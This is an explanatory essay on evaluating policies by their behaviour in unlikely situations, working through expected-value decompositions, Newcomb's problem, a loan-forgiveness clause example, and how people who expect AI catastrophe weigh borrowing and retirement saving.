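# Judging policies by what they do in unlikely states of the world

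## Policies, rare situations and expected value

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, a firm, a government) should choose when it does not know how things will turn out. Many of its examples concern single acts, such as whether to take an umbrella. But an agent can also choose a policy, which is a rule that fixes what it does in every situation it might face. If the agent has bound itself to the rule by contract, law, reputation or resolve, the policy is a commitment.

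Most of the situations that a policy covers never come up. Families, for example, plan for fires they will not have. A situation R is rare if the agent, given its policy, will probably never be in it. Two policies can differ only in R. For instance, two loan contracts might differ only in what the borrower owes after an accident. Anyone choosing between such policies must decide how much weight, if any, to give to conduct in R.

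### Why a plan covers what it prevents

Game theorists study agents whose results depend on one another's choices. They have worked with complete rules of this kind, which they call strategies, since John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded the field in the 1940s. If each player writes down in advance what she would do at every point the game could reach, an umpire can play the whole game from those instructions. A long game then reduces to one choice per player, but each player may have a great many strategies to choose from. Bonanno (2015), in the textbook *Game Theory*, counts 24 for a player with three decision points that offer three, two and four options. Ten decision points with ten options each would give ten billion.

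Bonanno offers a few justifications for including an entry on a player's sheet for her second decision even when her opening move rules out ever reaching it. She might make the wrong opening move by mistake, or a third party playing on her behalf might. Another justification is that the strategy is the other player's belief about what she would do.

The payoffs in his example show how much that belief can matter. Player 1 can take 2 at the start or hand the choice to Player 2. He can then take 1 and leave her 3, or pass the move back. If he passes it back, she gets 1 whatever she does, but one of her options gives him 2 and the other gives him nothing. If he expects her to choose the generous option, he will pass the move back and she will end up with 1. She therefore does better to take 2 at the start, and the game never reaches her second move because of what he expects her to do there.

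Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argued that the usual reading of "strategy" as a plan of action does not fit how game theorists use the word. He took an equilibrium strategy to include both the plan and the considerations that make it a good one. That reading suits Player 1, whose unused entry helps explain her opening move.

Game theorists also ask whether a policy's choices are rational in situations that never arise. *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (Milchtaich, 2026) describes subgame perfection, the standard test for games in which players see every earlier move. It requires each choice to be one that a rational player would make on reaching that point. This rules out non-credible threats, which would hurt the player who carried them out. A plan can have a high expected value overall and still fail the test.

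### The expected value of a policy

Expected value is an average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. Let u (for utility) be a number measuring how much the agent values a result. The expected utility of a policy π is then

EU(π) = P(R|π)·E[u|R,π] + (1 − P(R|π))·E[u|not R,π].

P(R|π) is the probability that an agent with policy π ends up in R. E[u|R,π] is its expected utility if it does, and E[u|not R,π] is its expected utility if it does not. π appears in every term, which is easy to miss because a reader who comes to a clause about R naturally looks only at E[u|R,π].

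Sometimes a policy for a rare situation R affects expected value only through what happens in R. Suppose a shop has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flood each year. A flood costs the owner $200,000 if her plan is to run, but $50,000 if her plan is to carry the stock upstairs first. The better plan is worth 0.001 × $150,000 = $150 a year, since her plan changes neither the chance of a flood nor what happens in dry years. This is a direct effect, meaning the change in the value of being in R, weighted by the probability of R.

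People do notice policies. Suppose the same owner sells a machine at a profit of $40, and one machine in 1,000 breaks. She considers promising $200 to any buyer whose machine breaks, and buyers who hear of the promise will pay $1 more. She now earns $41 on a working machine and loses $159 on a broken one, for an average of 0.999 × $41 − 0.001 × $159 = $40.80. The payouts in R cost her about 20 cents a sale on average, and the higher price outside R brings in about a dollar. That dollar is an indirect effect of her policy, since it comes from other people's responses to it.

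A response can also change how likely R is. Suppose R is a burglary that costs a household $10,000 and has a 2% chance of happening each year, for an expected loss of $200 a year. Taking the burglar to court would cost another $500, but a household known to do so is half as likely to be burgled. Its expected loss is 1% of $10,500, or $105 a year. The policy therefore saves $95 a year on average, even though going to court after a burglary recovers nothing.

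The general split is exact. Write p for the probability of R under the old policy, a for the expected utility in R and b for the expected utility outside it, with p′, a′ and b′ for the new policy. Then

EU(π′) − EU(π) = p(a′ − a) + (p′ − p)(a′ − b′) + (1 − p)(b′ − b).

The term p(a′ − a) is the direct effect, and the other two terms make up the indirect effect. This split is partly a convention. If we weight the direct effect by the old probability, going to court costs $10 a year. If we use the new probability instead, it costs $5 and the indirect gain is $5 smaller, so the total is still $95.

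If R has a probability of one in a million, changing what happens there by a million dollars has a direct effect of one dollar. But the last term is multiplied by 1 − p, which is almost 1 when R is rare, so a response that changes life outside R counts at nearly full value. Through such responses, a clause nobody expects to use can be the most valuable one in a contract.

A policy has indirect effects only if a predictor responds to it. A predictor is anyone who acts on a forecast of what the agent would do, such as the buyer, the burglar, or a bank deciding whether to lend. Philosophers often use an idealised predictor called Omega, who is almost never wrong, but predictors with middling accuracy also produce indirect effects. Predictors respond to the policy they forecast, so if the shop owner keeps her refund promise secret, she pays for the broken machines and earns no extra dollar.

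The formula has a gap when a policy makes R strictly impossible. An agent normally uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities on new evidence, but the rule is undefined for evidence that had a probability of zero. E[u|R,π] then has no value without a further assumption about how the agent could have reached R. The problem does not arise if R has even a small positive probability. Milchtaich addresses it for games in which players cannot see every earlier move. A player who reaches a point that the agreed strategies rule out must guess who deviated, and standard theories let the analyst choose that guess rather freely. Milchtaich proposes a cautious rule that excludes an action only if some alternative does at least as well under every belief consistent with the strategies.

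### Before and after the agent knows

Judging a policy ex ante means judging it before the agent learns which situation it is in, and judging it ex post means judging it afterwards. The shop owner's promise is worth 80 cents a sale ex ante. Ex post, when the machine has broken and the buyer has already paid the extra dollar, keeping the promise costs her $200 and brings in nothing if nobody else will hear about it. Both calculations are correct, because R had a probability of one in 1,000 when she made the promise and has a probability of 1 now. Much of the value of contracts and courts comes from holding people to the ex ante answer when the ex post answer has become more attractive.

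Judging ex post is different from judging by results, because the owner at the counter still has a choice to make and is using better information to make it. Someone who approves of a past policy because things went well may be approving of luck.

A bad policy for a rare situation can go unnoticed for a very long time through luck. An owner has about a 97% chance of getting through thirty years without a flood (0.999 multiplied by itself thirty times), whether the plan is to run or to save the stock. Thirty years without a flood are therefore no evidence about which plan is better. A bad result can also mislead. If two machines break in the first week, the refund promise looks like a mistake, though its expected value was positive when she made it.

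Indirect effects make a policy's record even harder to interpret. A promise that no buyer ever calls on may still have earned the seller a dollar on every sale. Counting how often a clause was used would miss those earnings.

### Four decision theories and Newcomb's problem

The formula does not specify what the agent should assume its choice affects, or whether it should use its earlier probabilities or its current ones. Decision theorists disagree on both points, and they usually illustrate the disagreement with Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first published in 1969.

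*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which a participant finds two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or both. Before she began to deliberate, a predictor examined her and put the million in the opaque box only if he forecast that she would take that box alone. She has good reason to think his forecasts are usually right, and nothing she does now can change what is in the box.

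Under **causal decision theory (CDT)**, an agent chooses the act with the best expected causal consequences, given what she now knows. A participant who follows CDT takes both boxes, because her choice cannot change whether the million is there, and taking both yields $1,000 more however likely she thinks it is to be there.

An agent following **evidential decision theory (EDT)** chooses the act it would be gladdest to learn it had chosen, given what it now knows. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the expected payoff is $900,000 given that the agent takes one box and $101,000 given that it takes two, so it takes one. It makes the same choice whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

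A follower of **updateless decision theory (UDT)** acts on the policy that looked best before they learned their situation. *SUDT*, a forum post that presents a simplified version of a theory by Wei Dai, treats a policy as a function from situations to actions and picks the one with the highest expected utility under the original probabilities. Before the examination, a policy of taking one box had far better prospects, so a follower of UDT takes one.

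In **functional decision theory (FDT)**, set out in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and chooses as if it were setting that output wherever anyone runs or predicts the function. If the predictor's forecast in Newcomb's problem depends on the same function, the output "one box" goes with a full box, so an agent following FDT takes one box.

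Three of the four agree here, for different reasons. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) trace the difference between EDT and CDT to one probability. Both theories average over the facts that the act cannot influence, such as the contents of the box, but EDT uses the probability of those facts given the act, while CDT uses their unconditional probability. They describe FDT as structurally close to CDT but with a wider notion of influence, because it treats the forecast as depending on the participant's decision procedure even though the forecast comes before she acts.

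Neal notes that fifty-seven years of argument have produced no consensus. He defends taking both boxes against any predictor that could exist with present technology, but makes an exception for near-perfect prediction, which he thinks would require simulating the participant's thoughts. On a functionalist view of consciousness, where the right kind of processing is enough for a mind, the participant could not tell whether she was the simulation. Since the simulation's choice determines what goes into the box, he concludes that CDT favours taking one box in that case.

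If the participant could bind herself before the examination, a follower of CDT would also want her to bind herself to taking one box, because this would cause the favourable forecast. The disagreement is over what she should do if she never had the opportunity. Isaacs and Levinstein also mention Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, which is roughly the view that she should do whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to at the beginning of her life.

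### Three questions for the cases

In an expected value calculation, a rare situation counts in proportion to its probability, which may be close to zero. Some people would round a small enough probability down to zero, so that the situation would not count at all.

What a policy would do in an unlikely situation can matter a lot through other people's responses to it. How much it matters depends on who can predict the policy and what they do about it.

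Decision theories differ on whether a branch still counts once the agent knows that it did not happen. Suppose an agent has seen how a coin landed. Followers of CDT and EDT choose by what they now know, so they give the other side of the coin no weight. A follower of UDT still gives it the probability of one half that it had before the toss.

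## Two loans that differ only if the borrower has an accident

In 2015 a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making, compared two loans of $10,000, one to a rich borrower and one to a poor borrower. The commenter, 50lbsofstorkmeat, supposed that each borrower had a 0.1% chance of an accident before repaying. After an accident, the rich borrower can pay both the bank and the hospital. The poor borrower can't, and if the bank has first claim on her money, she goes without treatment and loses a leg to gangrene.

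Loan A costs $1,000 in interest, and the bank enforces it whatever happens. Loan B costs $1,010, and the bank forgives the debt in the rare situation R, where an accident leaves the borrower unable to pay. 50lbsofstorkmeat thought a bank would be indifferent between the two loans, while a poor borrower would prefer B and a rich one would prefer A.

### What the clause is worth and what it costs

Suppose first that both loans cost $1,000. A borrower who has no accident repays $11,000 either way, and so does a rich borrower who has one. A poor borrower who has an accident repays $11,000 and loses her leg under Loan A, but under Loan B she repays nothing and keeps her leg. Loan B is at least as good for the borrower in every state and better in one, so she should take it even if she doesn't know how likely the accident is. CDT, EDT, UDT and FDT all agree, since she is choosing before anything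 has happened. If she gave R no weight at all, she would have no reason to prefer either loan.

The bank does have a reason to care. At equal prices it would lose $11,000 on one loan in 1,000, or $11 a loan on average, so it charges more for B. At the price in the forum post it expects

0.999 × $1,010 − 0.001 × $10,000 = $998.99,

which is $1.01 less than it earns on Loan A. The post allowed for the $10,000 that the bank loses after an accident, but not for the interest that it also fails to collect. The break-even interest r solves 0.999r − $10 = $1,000, which gives about $1,011.01. At that price the borrowers' positions are as follows.

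| | No accident (99.9%) | Accident (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor borrower, Loan A | repays $11,000 | repays $11,000 and loses a leg |
| Poor borrower, Loan B | repays $11,011.01 | repays nothing and keeps the leg |
| Rich borrower, Loan A | repays $11,000 | repays $11,000 |
| Rich borrower, Loan B | repays $11,011.01 | repays $11,011.01 |

A poor borrower's average repayment under Loan B is 0.999 × $11,011.01, or $11,000, the same as she would repay under Loan A. On average the clause costs her no money, and it removes a 0.1% chance of losing a leg. Let L be the dollar value of the harm she avoids, minus the cost of the treatment. Her gain is 0.001 × L, or $200 if L is $200,000.

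That $200 combines a direct effect and an indirect one. In R she is better off by L plus the $11,000 she no longer repays, and weighting this by 0.001 gives a direct effect of $211. The indirect effect is the bank's higher price, which costs her $11 outside R. The shop owner made the refund promise because of how other people would respond to it, but here the response is a cost. The bank can respond this way without being good at predicting the borrower's character, because the clause is in the contract.

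A rich borrower never triggers the clause, so she would pay about $11 for nothing and should take Loan A. This holds even if she gives R its full probability, because both loans work the same way for her in R.

### Judging the loan by how it turned out

Of every 1,000 poor borrowers who take Loan B, about 999 will have no accident and will find that Loan A would have been $11.01 cheaper. Together they pay an extra $11,000, which equals the debt that the bank forgives the one who has an accident. When each of the 999 signed, she could not know that she would have no accident. She had to choose between paying an extra $11 and running a 0.1% risk of losing a leg, and by that comparison she chose well.

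People find this hard to keep in mind. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described medical decisions and monetary gambles to people, told them how each turned out, and asked them to rate the thinking behind it. The raters knew everything relevant that the decision maker had known, but they still rated the thinking as better when the result was good. The first of these experiments had only 20 participants. Aiyer and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 people online and found the same bias.

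Results can still be evidence about the probabilities. If ten of the 1,000 borrowers had accidents, the bank should suspect that 0.1% was too low. But a single borrower learns very little from not having an accident. If she had been unsure whether her risk was 0.1% or 1%, avoiding one would shift the odds between those two figures by less than 1%. Even 1,000 loans are a small sample. If the risk is 0.1%, there is about a 37% chance that none of the borrowers has an accident, in which case they would all have done better with Loan A.

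One critic on the forum called the proposal a forced transfer from borrowers who could repay to borrowers who could not. That is accurate after the fact, but it would be equally accurate of fire insurance. When the poor borrowers sign, none of them knows which group she will be in, and each gains by her own judgment. The complaint is stronger for a rich borrower if the law requires her to take Loan B, since she knows from the start that she will only pay in.

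### Why a dollar is worth more after an accident

The clause is a small insurance policy sold with the loan. If the borrower valued every dollar equally and had no leg at stake, L would be zero, and she would be indifferent to the clause at the break-even price. Insurance is worth buying because money helps people more in some situations than in others.

One reason is diminishing marginal utility, which means that an extra dollar adds less to a person's well-being the more she already has. Daniel Bernoulli built a theory of risk on this idea in a 1738 Latin paper, translated in 1954 as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*. He imagined a very poor man holding a lottery ticket with equal chances of paying nothing or 20,000 ducats. He argued that the man would be sensible to sell it for 9,000 ducats, less than its average payout of 10,000, and that a rich man would be sensible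 to buy it at that price. Bernoulli proposed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has, so utility grows with the logarithm of wealth.

He then applied the rule to a merchant he called Caius, who is shipping goods worth 10,000 rubles from Amsterdam to Petersburg at a time of year when five ships in 100 are lost. The average loss is 500 rubles, but the cheapest insurance costs 800. By Bernoulli's calculation, Caius should buy it if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles and should otherwise go uninsured. Someone with more than about 14,243 rubles would gain by selling him the policy. A premium can therefore exceed the average loss and still benefit both sides.

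A LessWrong post, *When Is Insurance Worth It?*, applies the same logarithmic rule to a motorcycle whose repairs and possible replacement cost about $860 a year on average. A household with $25,000 should be willing to pay up to $912 for full cover, but one with $32,000 should pay no more than $899 and so turn down a policy priced at $900.

The rule also gives a price for the loan clause. Suppose that no leg is at stake, that an accident costs $8,000, and that the bank forgives the loan after any accident, even if the borrower could have paid. A borrower who will have $20,000 when the loan falls due would have $1,000 left after an accident under Loan A and $12,000 under Loan B. With logarithmic utility, she should be willing to pay about $22 extra for the clause, twice the bank's cost. A borrower with $200,000 should be willing to pay about $11.16, only 15 cents above the bank's cost.

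But the borrower in the original example risks more than a tighter budget, because the $11,000 saves her leg. Bernoulli considered a similar case, in which a rich prisoner has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom. The prisoner may value the extra ducats more than a poorer man would. Bernoulli set such cases aside as rare exceptions and worked with smooth changes in wealth. Under the logarithmic rule, losing everything is also infinitely bad, and *Non-Obvious Benefits of Insurance*, another LessWrong post, objects that bankruptcy is not. For the poor borrower, it is safer to estimate L directly, which covers the leg as well as the money.

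### Who takes Loan B

Several commenters doubted that a bank could sell Loan B at the price in the example. Their main objection was adverse selection, which happens when the people most likely to claim on an insurance policy are also the most likely to buy it, and the insurer cannot tell who they are.

Suppose that half the borrowers are rich and that at first everyone takes Loan B. Only poor borrowers use the clause, so the bank forgives one loan in 2,000. The break-even repayment, r, solves 0.9995r − $5 = $1,000, which gives about $1,005.50. Rich borrowers can each save $5.50 by switching to Loan A, so they switch. With only poor borrowers left, the break-even repayment goes back up to $1,011.01.

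In this case the process stops there. The poor borrowers lose a subsidy of $5.50 each, but their loan is still worth $200 more to them than Loan A. The market would collapse only if borrowers who want the clause also left, which can happen if they know things about their own risk that the bank does not.

Suppose that the poor borrowers' accident risks are spread evenly between zero and 0.2%, and that each borrower knows her own. The average is still 0.1%, so the bank starts by charging about $11 for the clause. The safest borrowers find this too expensive and take Loan A. The average risk among those who remain is higher, so the bank raises the price and a few more leave. How many eventually leave depends on L. If L is $200,000, about 97% of the poor borrowers keep Loan B and pay about $11.29 for the clause. If L is $5,000, fewer than half keep it, and they pay about $16.76. If L is zero,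 nobody is willing to pay a price that covers the bank's costs, and Loan B disappears.

In *Opportunity Unraveled*, Herbst and Hendren (2021) found signs of such a collapse in American student lending. They used a survey that asked more than 20,000 first-year college students in 2012 about their prospects and followed up five years later. The students' answers helped to predict their later earnings, employment and loan repayment, even after the researchers accounted for everything a lender could observe. Herbst and Hendren then estimated what lenders would have to charge for several kinds of loan that private companies do not offer. For a loan forgiven if the borrower is unemployed, the median student would have to repay $1.19 in today's money for every dollar borrowed. For a loan that she could get written off after falling behind on payments, she would have to repay $1.87. They estimated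 that students would pay something extra for this protection, but none would pay enough to make the loans profitable.

Loan B may be less exposed to this problem. A first-year student knows a fair amount about her chances of dropping out or struggling to repay, but she probably knows less about her chances of being hit by a car. Einav and Finkelstein (2011), in *Selection in Insurance Markets*, report that researchers have found adverse selection in some insurance markets and not in others. In a few, lower-risk people buy more insurance, which can happen if caution leads people both to insure themselves and to avoid accidents.

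One commenter pointed out that borrowers were already free to negotiate a hardship clause. 50lbsofstorkmeat replied that people don't ask about forgiveness because asking makes the bank suspect they are planning to default. A critic objected that nothing similar stops banks from offering these loans themselves, which they would do if the loans were profitable. 50lbsofstorkmeat's reply also partly supports the point about adverse selection, because the bank is treating the request as a sign of hidden risk.

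The proposed remedy was to make forgiveness the standard term and give a discount to borrowers who opt out. Asking for protection would then no longer set a borrower apart. The rich would still have a reason to opt out, but many people might not bother for $5.50. If the law made the clause compulsory, the price would stay at $1,005.50 and the rich would pay half the cost of protecting the poor. Another commenter mentioned British banks that had pressured people into buying payment protection insurance they did not need, and later had to repay billions of pounds. A standard clause could also make rich borrowers pay for protection they do not need, on a smaller scale.

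### Carelessness and false claims

The example assumes a 0.1% chance of an accident under both loans. Moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care or claim more when someone else bears the cost, could raise that chance under the loan with the forgiveness clause. If the clause doubled it to 0.2%, the break-even interest would be about $1,022.04. An increase that large seems unlikely, since few people would risk a leg to have $11,000 forgiven.

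False claims are a more plausible problem. If one borrower in 100 passed off an ordinary failure to pay as hardship, the bank would forgive 1.1% of its loans and would have to charge about $1,122. An honest poor borrower would then pay $122 more than under Loan A, mostly to cover false claims. The clause would still be worth buying if L were $200,000, but not if L were $100,000.

50lbsofstorkmeat suggested that a court or an agreed mediator could decide whether a borrower was unable to pay through no fault of her own. For example, a borrower with a car loan would keep the car if she won. Checking claims costs money, and the bank would add that to the price of the loan. A critic added that lenders might replace car loans with leases that include an option to buy, since they can always repossess a leased car. The clause would then change how everyone pays for a car, including people who never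 have an accident.

Herbst and Hendren argue that moral hazard cannot destroy a market the way adverse selection can. A lender can start by forgiving a very small amount, which gives borrowers very little reason to change their behaviour. That change costs the lender little even compared with the amount forgiven. But any forgiveness attracts the borrowers who expect to use it, and their claims cost the lender money from the first dollar.

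### Bankruptcy as a clause in every loan

Another objection was that Loan A does not exist, because a poor borrower can have her debt cancelled in bankruptcy, so the bank cannot make her pay interest before she gets her leg treated. In the United States this is partly true. Under Chapter 7 bankruptcy, a debtor gives up any assets that the law does not exempt, and the court cancels most of her debts. Under Chapter 13, she keeps her assets but repays from future income. Both are less generous than Loan B, and filing costs money.

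A 2005 change in this law gives some evidence on the value and cost of forgiveness. Congress made bankruptcy more expensive and less generous, which moved American borrowers some way from Loan B towards Loan A. Gross, Kluender and colleagues (2020), in *The Economic Consequences of Bankruptcy Reform*, estimate that the filing rate fell by roughly half. They compared groups of borrowers with different credit scores, since the reform reduced filing more in some groups than in others. Credit card interest rates fell by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points for each percentage point fall in the risk of filing.

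In the loan example, a one-percentage-point change in the chance of forgiveness would move the break-even interest by about 1.1% of the sum lent. The comparison with credit cards is rough, because a card has no fixed term and people who don't file for bankruptcy often fail to repay in full too. Still, lenders did charge for forgiveness roughly as the example assumes, and when the law reduced forgiveness, they passed much of the saving on to borrowers.

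The reform also reduced protection in the situation the clause is for. Going into hospital without health insurance raised a person's chance of filing for bankruptcy by 1.5 percentage points before 2005, but by only 0.4 points afterwards. Gross and colleagues found no change in filers' incomes, judging by the typical income in their postcodes, although supporters had said the law would stop abuse by people who could afford to pay, and it included an income test for that purpose. The law seems to have deterred many people with real medical emergencies from filing, and in exchange everyone else got slightly cheaper credit.

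Whether the exchange was worth it depends on L, which interest rates do not show. Forgiveness can help borrowers and still cost more than it is worth. Herbst and Hendren estimate that student loans repaid only by those who find work would give students $1.42 of benefit per dollar of net public cost, while making student debt easier to write off would give them only $0.79.

### Disagreeing about the clause and disagreeing about R

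The critics' objections on the forum depended on counting the accident, even though its probability was only 0.1%. A bank that gave the accident no weight would sell Loan B for $1,000 and lose $11 a loan. Adverse selection and moral hazard are reasons to think the clause costs more than $11, and bankruptcy is a reason to think it adds less than 0.001 × L. Someone can accept all of these objections and still judge each loan by its results in every state, weighted by probability.

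An objection to weighing R would have to hold even without those problems, for an honest borrower of average risk who can buy the clause at cost and has no other protection. She might say that the accident almost certainly won't happen and that she would rather have the $11. Whether anyone may reasonably ignore a one-in-1,000 risk is a separate question from whether banks should sell Loan B.

Both kinds of objector sign Loan A, so they can be hard to tell apart, but they would choose differently if the stakes were higher. Suppose the accident threatened the borrower's life instead of her leg, and she put L at $10 million. The clause would then be worth about $10,000 to her. A borrower who had turned it down because false claims had pushed its price to $122 would now buy it, but one who had turned it down because the accident was too unlikely to think about would still refuse, since the accident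 is no more likely than before.

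## Borrowing against a future that will probably not arrive

Just as the borrower who turned down the forgiveness clause ignored a small chance of disaster, someone who expects the world to end may be tempted to ignore the small chance that it survives. Suppose she thinks the world has only a 10% chance of still existing when a loan falls due. She has to repay only in that unlikely situation, R, so it may seem that she should borrow all she can and enjoy the money now.

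Let G be the utility she gains from the extra spending, which she enjoys whether or not the world survives. Let H be the utility she loses by repaying, which happens only in R. Then

EU(borrow) − EU(don't borrow) = 0.1(G − H) + 0.9G = G − 0.1H.

She should borrow only if H is less than ten times G, and a ruined old age can easily make H larger than that. Say she normally spends $50,000 a year and borrows $100,000 for one extravagant year. At 6% interest she will owe about $574,000 in thirty years, and she will have to repay it from the $750,000 she was going to live on for fifteen years of retirement. That leaves her about $11,700 a year.

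Under Bernoulli's logarithmic rule, applied to each year's spending in base 10, tripling her spending for a year raises her utility by 0.48. The poorer retirement lowers it by 9.5 if she survives. At a 10% chance of survival, the expected loss is 0.95, about twice the gain. She should take the loan only if she puts the chance of survival below about 5%.

### Alice's fifty years

A forum commenter worked through a fuller example and doubted that people who expect AI to kill everyone have much reason to borrow so that they can spend while there is time. The commenter was taking part in a discussion of whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can, should already be raising interest rates. One argument that it should is that these people will borrow.

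In the example, Alice has $5 million in savings and future income, and plans to spend $100,000 a year for fifty years. Her utility each year is log₁₀(spending/$100), so a year at $100,000 is worth 3 and a year at $100, which would barely keep her alive, is worth 0. She then learns that the world has a 50% chance of ending in five years. If she doesn't change her plan, her expected utility is 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 15 = 82.5.

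The commenter compared this with two other plans, assuming that Alice can move money between years without paying interest. The last row of the table adds a more reckless plan.

| Plan | Yearly spending, first five years | Yearly spending afterwards, if she survives | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $100,000 | $100,000 | 82.5 |
| Spend heavily | $550,000 | $50,000 | 79.4 |
| Best plan | $181,818 | $90,909 | 82.9 |
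| Spend nearly everything | $999,100 | $100 | 20.0 |

The commenter's arithmetic is correct. Alice has only a 50% chance of enjoying a later dollar, so under the logarithmic rule her best plan is to spend half as much per year later as at first.

The improvement that the commenter called tiny does Alice as much good as about 3.1% more spending in every year she is alive. That is $156,000 on top of her $5 million, which most people would not call tiny. The improvement does look tiny as a rise in utility of 0.37 on 82.5, or 0.4%, but that percentage is less informative because it depends on where utility is set to zero. If a year on $10,000 counted as zero instead, the best plan would be the same and the gain would be 1.3%.

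Getting the money early is harder. If the whole $5 million is future salary, she would have to borrow $409,000 without security or interest. If each dollar she spends early costs her $1.50 later, the best plan raises early spending only to about $127,000, and the gain shrinks by four-fifths. If it costs her $2, she should not change her spending.

The result also depends on the 50% chance that Alice survives past the fifth year. If that chance is only 10%, the best plan is to spend about $526,000 a year for the first five years and $52,600 a year afterwards. Changing her plan is now worth as much to her as 77% more spending in every year. She still saves 47% of her money for years she thinks she has only a 10% chance of reaching, because they make up 45 of her fifty years.

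Alice's choice also depends on the logarithmic rule. If she valued every dollar equally, she would spend all $5 million in the first five years at either probability. If the value of an extra dollar fell with the square of her spending, she would be more cautious than the logarithmic rule implies, and at a probability of 50% she would raise early spending only to about $136,000.

### Betting on doom

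iter.ca's *Loans are bets on doom* explains why an ordinary bet on the end of the world fails: the winner can't collect. She can take her winnings in advance, though. If a sceptic gives her $100 today and she promises him $200 in ten years, the bet is a loan at 7.18% a year with all the interest due at the end. If she values every dollar equally, she gains by it whenever she puts the chance of survival below 50%.

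The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the paper on FDT, have a bet of this kind. Caplan paid $100 up front, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity still exists in 2030. That is a real interest rate of about 5.5% a year over thirteen years.

The borrower has to spend the money to benefit from it, and then she may be unable to repay. If she sets the money aside to be safe, she gains nothing in either world. iter.ca suggests a mortgage that defers as much of the repayment as possible, since the lender can take the land if she fails to pay. She can live on the land in the meantime, but she needs to own land first.

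One participant in the forum debates concluded that no available loan lets people gain much from predicting doom. Smaller gains are possible. One AI forecaster, for example, kept a student loan instead of paying it off and financed a car over the longest term on offer. Payments like these are small enough to cover from ordinary income if the world carries on.

Participants in the debates also disagreed about whether such borrowing is honest. One called it fraud to borrow with the end of the world in mind. Another replied that every contract implicitly lapses if humanity dies out, so a borrower who could and would repay if humanity survives isn't being dishonest. The reply seems right. The lender thinks the world will probably survive and the borrower thinks it probably won't, so each expects to gain, as in any fair bet.

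If a borrower plans to default, H is smaller because bankruptcy would cost her less than repaying. The loan then looks better to her, but only because she has moved part of the loss in R onto the lender. He would not have agreed to that if he had known, and he does not gain in any state of the world. A third participant thought that breaking a contract could be justified if the benefits were large enough. That may be a defence of taking the money, but it gives the lender no reason to offer it.

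### Researchers who stopped saving

A worker who spends her savings or stops paying into a pension is in effect borrowing from herself in old age, and she needs no lender to do it. Wong (2025), in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, reported on AI safety researchers who had stopped saving for retirement.

Not all of these people expect to die. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) reported that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, was not paying into his 401(k), an American retirement account that usually penalises early withdrawals, because he wanted money he could reach in a catastrophe. He was planning for a catastrophe he might survive, which is a reason to save elsewhere rather than to spend.

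Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* summarises a Business Insider report on six researchers. Five of them gave an overall estimate of the risk of extinction or catastrophe from AI.

| Researcher | Estimated risk | Retirement saving |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% over the next century | saves as much as he can |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | about 70% in his lifetime | still plans for retirement |
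| Nate Soares | over 50% within ten years | has paid nothing into his 401(k) for about ten years |
| David Krueger | over 50%, possibly within five years | spends no time planning for it |
| Adam Gleave | 15% over several decades | saves more than before |

*AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*, a Swedish article in Dagens PS, reports that Yampolskiy told Business Insider there is still a 0.1% chance of survival and he would rather not be poor if it happens. With only a 0.1% chance of living past the fifth year, Alice's best plan would leave her less than $1,000 a year. But Yampolskiy's figure covers a century, and he would need the money long before the end of it. If the yearly risk were constant, a 0.1% chance of lasting a hundred years would imply a 25% chance of lasting twenty, which is a much better reason to save than the one he gave.

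Soares, who wrote the FDT paper with Yudkowsky, may have gone too far in the other direction. If Alice faced a 50% risk at the end of ten years, her best plan would cut later spending by a sixth, not to zero. But Soares puts the risk above 50%, and he could start saving again if the ten years pass safely. The adjustment is smaller for someone with a lower estimate. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. At exactly 10%, Alice would cut later spending by only about 2%.

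A forum post, *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, proposes the simpler rule of saving some percentage of what one would save in a normal world, on the grounds that savings won't matter if advanced AI kills everyone or makes everyone very rich. Under the logarithmic rule, the probability of a normal world would be too low a percentage. If that probability is 50%, Alice's later spending should be half her early spending, but her early spending has gone up, so she keeps 91% of what she would normally have kept for later.

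Gleave also worries that AI might take his job without making him rich, in which case savings would matter more than usual. The probability of doom alone therefore can't settle how much to save, because money would be much more useful in some worlds without doom than in others.

### When to plan only for survival

A second example from the interest-rate discussion shows where people go wrong. Alice and Bob agree there is a 50% chance the Earth will explode tomorrow. Bob offers Alice $1 million today for her $1.5 million holiday home, which she would hand over the day after tomorrow. By one calculation, she gains $1 million for certain and loses the home half the time, for an average profit of $250,000. By another, the deal makes no difference if everyone dies and costs her $500,000 if they live, for an average loss of $250,000.

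The calculations differ in what they assume the money is worth to her if the world ends. If she can't do anything enjoyable with it in a day, it is worth nothing in that case and she should refuse. If she spends all of it on a party, she gives up a $1.5 million home half the time, so she should accept only if the party is worth more than $750,000 to her, and few people could get that much out of one day.

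If Alice can't use the money before the world might end, she can plan as though it will survive. Both options give the same result if the world ends, so that state cancels out when she compares their expected utilities. The remaining difference is a direct effect, and the probability of survival changes its size but not which option is better. She would refuse Bob's offer whether the chance of survival was 50% or 1%.

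This reasoning is sometimes called survival-weighted planning. In 2026 a forum writer who expected an AI disaster gave the example of selling shares in AI companies, reasoning that if people were still around to enjoy the money in 2040, OpenAI's shares would probably be worthless. Gleave has bought shares in companies that supply chips and computing power for AI, because he expects them to do well in a world where he struggles to find work. Both consider what an investment will be worth when they need the money, but they disagree about what the world will look like then.

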